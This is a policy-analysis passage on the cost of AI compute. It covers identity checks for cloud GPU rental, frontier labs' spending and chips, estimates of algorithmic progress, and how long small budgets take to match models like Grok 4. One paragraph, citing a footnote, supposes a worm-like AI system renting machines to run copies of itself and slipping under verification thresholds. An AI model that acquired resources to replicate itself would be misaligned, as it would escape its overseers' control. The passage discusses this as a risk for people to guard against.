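The argument for wider checks has become stronger since 2023. Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with training, and their reasoning about it still holds, because $1,000 or $10,000 buys far too little compute to train a dangerous model from scratch. But the same sums now pay for a great deal of inference. A server rented for $87 an hour can run almost 400 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and someone looking for weaknesses in other people's software could use them all. The 2021 executive order was written with that kind of customer in mind.

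Wider checks would also make it harder to break a large order into small ones. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to avoid the reports, which Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim expected compute customers to do the same, so they wanted providers to look for customers with several accounts and to share information with each other. Competition law may restrict such exchanges, so they suggested asking the authorities for guidance and using private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

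They add in a footnote that an AI system that spread like a computer worm might try to rent machines to run copies of itself, and that verifying that each customer is a real person or company could stop it. Such a system would presumably start with small rentals, which a threshold set at the level of GPT-4 would miss.

The main objection to identity checks is that they show who the customer is but not what they are doing. Almost all small renters are students, researchers, hobbyists and ordinary businesses, and a hacker's rented server looks much like theirs from the outside. Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' work, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. A record of names would help the police after an attack, but would rarely give a provider grounds to refuse someone beforehand.

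Checks also create risks for honest customers. Every provider would have to store copies of passports or driving licences, and thieves could steal them. People with good reason to keep their work private, such as journalists or employees investigating their own company, might stop renting or rent in a country with looser rules. Egan and Heim warned that strict American rules could drive away customers who value privacy, even if the checks covered only large customers.

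Checking customers would add little to the price of most orders but a lot to the price of the smallest. If checking a document costs $2, for example, it would add 0.2% to a $1,000 rental but roughly double the price of renting a gaming card for an evening at $0.28 an hour. The total across an industry can be very large. American financial institutions spent about $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite. Such rules also take effort to enforce. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

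A tiered system would avoid some of these costs. Egan and Heim suggested combining their scheme with the 2021 order, so that every provider would check all its customers lightly and those near the frontier thoroughly. Amazon already requires a confirmed phone number and a payment card, which together come close to a light check. Marketplaces would have to change the most, and they have the cheapest GPUs and the smallest margins to pay for the checks. For training, it would be more useful to lower the threshold for thorough checks. A threshold at the level of GPT-4 would miss every team with $10 million or less, while one at 760 H100s would catch the largest of those teams regardless of nationality.

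## How large is the gap to the frontier labs, and is it closing?

xAI's Grok 4, the largest AI training run with a published estimate, took about 1,200 times as much compute as $1 million buys at the reference rate. The gap in compute is widening, because the companies that train the most capable models (the frontier labs) multiply their spending every year. However, training a model of any fixed ability keeps getting cheaper. If the cost falls fourfold a year, $1 million will pay for a model like Grok 4 in about five years, and possibly much sooner.

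### The largest training runs

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP, which would cost $1.2 billion at the reference rate. The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates for other large runs.

| Model | FLOP | Quality of estimate | Cost at reference rate | Multiple of a $10 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1×10^25 | Low precision | $51 million | 5 |
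| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8×10^25 | High precision | $91 million | 9 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 6.4×10^25 | Low precision | $150 million | 15 |
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | 4.6×10^26 | High precision | $1.1 billion | 110 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1.5×10^26 | Speculative | $360 million | 36 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5×10^26 | Speculative | $1.2 billion | 120 |

Most labs no longer publish how much compute they use, so Epoch AI infers some of its figures from benchmark scores. On models whose compute is known, that method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

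Larger runs have probably taken place since. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an outsider's guesses of 1.3×10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic, and 2×10^28 FLOP by 2028. At the reference rate, those runs would cost $3.1 billion and $48 billion.

Labs also have reasons not to put all their compute into one run. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A much larger run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which Josh You of Epoch AI calls "pretty irresponsible" in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI needs those GPUs to serve users and test new ideas. Comparing single runs therefore understates how much more compute a lab has than a small team.

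### Yearly spending and chips

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending in that 2026 quarter averaged about $4.5 million an hour, so it spent the equivalent of the largest of the five budgets about every two hours. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

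The labs spend only part of this money on making better models. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training that year and $2.7 billion on inference. Comparing total spending therefore overstates the labs' research advantage by about a factor of two.

Even the smaller companies that compete with the frontier labs spend far more than $10 million. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute over recent 12-month periods. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the two combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

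At the reference price, $10 million rents 380 H100s for a year. The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates of the compute available to each lab at the end of 2025.

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Multiple of 380 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4,600 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 4,200 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 3,100 |
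| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2,600 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1,600 |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both companies also use their chips for other work, such as choosing what appears in people's feeds. All these figures are a year old. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and would reach about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if it grew at the same rate again.

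### How much of the money goes into the final run?

Most research compute goes into work that never becomes a product, such as small-scale experiments, training-data generation and unreleased models. Denain and Wu estimated the share of three companies' research compute spending that went to the final training runs for their released models. They took MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending from stock-market filings and used an earlier estimate of about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024. They estimated the cost of each final run from its FLOP and divided each company's total by its research compute spending.

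| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because it can learn from the leaders' mistakes and successes. It can read their papers, hire people who have heard what works, study how their models behave, or train on text that a stronger model wrote. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. The company should then be able to put a larger share of its compute into final training runs.

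MiniMax fits this explanation. Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai is also a follower, but its share is close to OpenAI's.

Three companies are too few to settle the question, and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. That model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final training runs, but it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, which is too low because the research spending still includes Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's filing omits the cost of research hardware the company owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

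If a small team with a $1 million budget had to experiment as much as these companies do, it could spend only $96,000 to $226,000 on its final training run. Grok 4's training run would then be 5,300 to 12,500 times as large as the team's, compared with 1,200 times if the team spent the whole budget on the final run. A team that follows a published recipe, as nanochat's users do, can spend nearly all of its budget on that run.

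### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs help small teams and large companies at the same time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the relationship between money and results in two steps:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into FLOP and improves when chips become cheaper or faster. The function f_a converts FLOP into performance and improves when developers find better training methods. Progress in either has two effects:

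- The **access effect** is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it.
- The **performance effect** is that a given sum of money buys better performance, so large spenders move ahead too.

Suppose that training a model with a certain ability costs $100 million today and that the cost falls fourfold a year. A lab with $1 billion can train it now. A company with $10 million can afford it in 1.7 years, and a person with $10,000 in 6.6 years. By then, the lab's $1 billion will buy as much performance as $10 trillion does today, so the person will be able to train the old model but will still be as far behind the lab as before.

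Good evidence supports the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked for the smallest training run by a major developer that scored 15% on the MMLU-Pro test, after correcting for guessing. The compute required fell 50-fold between early 2023 and early 2025, which cut the cost at the reference rate from about $300,000 to $6,000.

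The performance effect weakens when there is a limit to how well a task can be done. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times the budget gains almost nothing, and small developers can catch up completely. But in direct competition a slight lead can be worth a lot, as in Pilz and colleagues' example of financial trading, where a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit.

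### Why the gap in compute is widening

The example assumes that everyone's budget stays the same, but the labs have increased theirs enormously. These are Epoch AI's estimates of growth per year:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5× (range 4–6×) |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–2025 | 4× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
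| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |
| Computing power of new AI chips sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Computing power per dollar of AI chips | 1.3× |

A team that spends $1 million every year gains only from the last row. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, the gap in FLOP is multiplied by 5 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.8, each year. A 1,200-fold gap would become 4,600-fold after one year and 68,000-fold after three. The gap would close only if frontier runs grew by less than 30% a year or the team raised much more money.

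The labs probably can't keep quadrupling their compute every year for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, and sustaining fourfold growth would require more than doubling that every year. Even if growth in frontier training runs slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate for new chips, the gap would still almost double each year.

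### How fast does better software cut the cost?

Better software here means any improvement in algorithms, training methods or data that lowers the compute needed for a given ability. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress. It matters more to a small team than better chips do, but nobody knows its speed precisely.

The traditional estimate, based on language models from 2012 to 2023, is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance threefold a year. Several later estimates are similar. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing about threefold. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Mertens and colleagues find that progress shared by all developers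 cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale and got somewhat higher estimates than earlier work.

Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models released from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the least compute used to reach each level of ability fell. The median decline is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by judgement is 60-fold. The post forecasts a 20-fold decline over the following year, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

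Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Trend lines like MIRI's are each based on a handful of models, and some have given absurd rates of up to 30,000-fold a year. The statistical models behind other estimates assume that all labs have equally good software at any given time, which could make the results wrong by almost a factor of ten. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in everyday use.

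Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI's figure describes followers, who can train their models on the outputs of the leaders' models. DistilBERT, an early example of this method, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute. That saving is possible only after someone else has trained the larger model, so the same method would not advance the frontier as fast.

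### Do small teams benefit less?

Some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions saved the same modest share of compute at every size. But the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level.

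Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the size of typical notable training runs in 2023 and estimate compute savings of 3,360-fold since 2012. Almost all of the savings came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and amount of text, both of which help large runs most. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the savings might be only 20-fold, less than chips improved over a similar period. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large budgets.

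Small teams get most of the benefit of these older inventions, so this result matters less for the five budgets than it seems to. At the reference rate, a run of 10^16 FLOP costs about two cents. A hobbyist with $1,000 can buy 40,000 times as much compute, and a team with $100,000 can train at the size where Gundlach and colleagues find the 3,360-fold savings. Small teams would fall behind if newer inventions helped only above about 10^25 FLOP, but there is little public evidence about runs of that size.

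The study also extrapolates a long way, since its largest model had 29 million parameters. It didn't test improvements in data, which Ho thinks account for much of recent progress, and it ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

Scale may matter more for discovering improvements than for using them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. A small team can use a new design once a lab publishes it, but would have struggled to show that it works. If labs keep their best methods secret, small teams have to wait for a leak or for someone else to find the same idea. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

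Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80–90% of frontier models' performance to compute, but that share may be too high. They calculate that compute grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of their data. The usual rule for estimating training compute, applied to Llama 2, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 imply growth of only about 76-fold, which would mean that better software accounted for more of the improvement.

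If algorithmic progress does depend on scale, limits on training runs would stay effective for longer. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, uses an earlier version of the results by Gundlach and colleagues to calculate how fast efficiency improved. It doubled about every 7 months as training compute grew historically, but only every 13 months, or about 1.9-fold a year, with compute held at 10^18 FLOP.

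The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is 1/500 of Grok 4's training compute. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, developers could match Grok 4 within that limit after 5.7 years. If it falls 1.9-fold a year, they would need 9.7 years, but that slower rate is estimated from much smaller training runs and may not apply at 10^24 FLOP.

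### How long would it take to catch up?

The time until a budget is large enough to match a particular model depends on the current gap and on how fast the cost falls:

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

For $1 million and Grok 4, with costs falling fourfold a year, this gives ln(1,200) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 5.1 years.

| Budget | Gap to Grok 4 | Cost falls 2.5-fold a year | Fourfold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
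| $1,000 | 1.2 million | 15.3 years | 10.1 years | 6.1 years |
| $10,000 | 120,000 | 12.8 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| $100,000 | 12,000 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| $1 million | 1,200 | **7.7** | **5.1** | **3.1** |
| $10 million | 120 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The slowest rate combines Forethought's 1.9-fold software progress with chips that improve 30% a year. Threefold software progress with the same chips would give about fourfold. Tenfold is roughly Ho's best guess. If only chips improved, a team with $1 million would need 27 years.

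These times are probably too long, because the cost of matching Grok 4 has fallen since its release. Moonshot matched it six months later with Kimi K2.5, which would cost $14 million to train at the reference rate. For a team with $1 million, that cost would have to fall 14-fold, which takes 2.9 years at the slowest rate in the table, 1.9 years if costs fall fourfold a year, and just over one year if they fall tenfold a year.

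A saving this large in six months can't be typical. Grok 4 may have used its compute inefficiently, and the estimate of its compute is speculative. Moonshot also had experienced staff and must have paid for experiments not included in the $14 million. If a small team had to spend the same share on experiments as the companies Denain and Wu studied, it would need another 1.1 to 1.7 years at fourfold progress.

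All these times are for matching one fixed model. If the team needs five years and frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest run by then will be about 3,000 times the size of Grok 4's.

### What the rent increases of 2026 change

Small teams fell somewhat further behind the frontier labs in 2026 because renting chips became more expensive. By May, GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. The growth of these two companies moves the frontier further away and probably also raises the price small teams pay for chips.

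H100 rents in November 2026 were close to those of October 2025, so H100 customers got almost no help from hardware over that year. If software progress alone cuts the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, a buyer with $1 million needs 6.5 years to close a 1,200-fold gap, compared with 5.2 years if chips also improve by 30% a year. B200 rents almost quadrupled between early March and early December. Software progress at that rate would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.3 over the same months, so training a model of the same ability on B200s would still have cost about 70% more in December than in March.

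The next table shows how further increases would change the time $1 million needs to match Grok 4.

| Yearly fall in cost before the increase | No increase | Rents rise 30% once | Rents rise fourfold once | Rents rise 30% every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 7.7 years | 8.0 years | 9.3 years | 18 years |
| Fourfold | 5.1 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Tenfold | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The last column assumes that the price of a FLOP rises 30% each year instead of falling as chips improve. A one-time price increase, even a fourfold one, delays a small team by about a year and a half at most. Rental prices that kept rising would cause a much longer delay, especially if software progress is slow. Chip makers would then have a strong reason to expand production, but the labs' demand could absorb the new supply for several years.

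### Cheap training and time to prepare

One view is that falling costs will eventually let small groups train dangerous models. A dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, requires a certain level of performance, and the access effect lowers the price of reaching that level each year. The ability remains just as harmful after the labs' models surpass it. Ho warns that if others can easily copy new methods, novices may be able to afford such a model soon after the labs first build one.

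Some specialised models are already cheap to train. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, which would cost $240 at the reference rate. They worry that similar biological tools could help people design weapons, although they expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

On the opposing view, the performance effect matters more. Better-funded developers will usually discover a dangerous ability first, so they and governments have time to prepare before it spreads. The developers can test new models for such abilities, warn the authorities and use the models to build defences. Even where performance on a task has a ceiling and small groups have caught up, a large company can run far more copies of its model.

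How soon small groups gain frontier abilities depends less on the cost of training than on whether the labs keep their models closed. By the arithmetic above, a team with $1 million is years away from training a model like Grok 4, but it can download open-weight models that have recently trailed the frontier by only about four months on Epoch AI's index. Someone could also steal a closed model. Falling training costs matter most for abilities that every large developer keeps to itself. Secrecy could delay the spread of those abilities by years, but not indefinitely.

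A head start also doesn't guarantee a good defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a protein model that designs a toxin for which a somewhat better model may not be able to find a cure. If a model is hard to control, its developer can't safely use it for defence, and withholding it only delays others, because the cost of building a similar one continues to fall. For such cases, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling the other things an attacker needs. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used.
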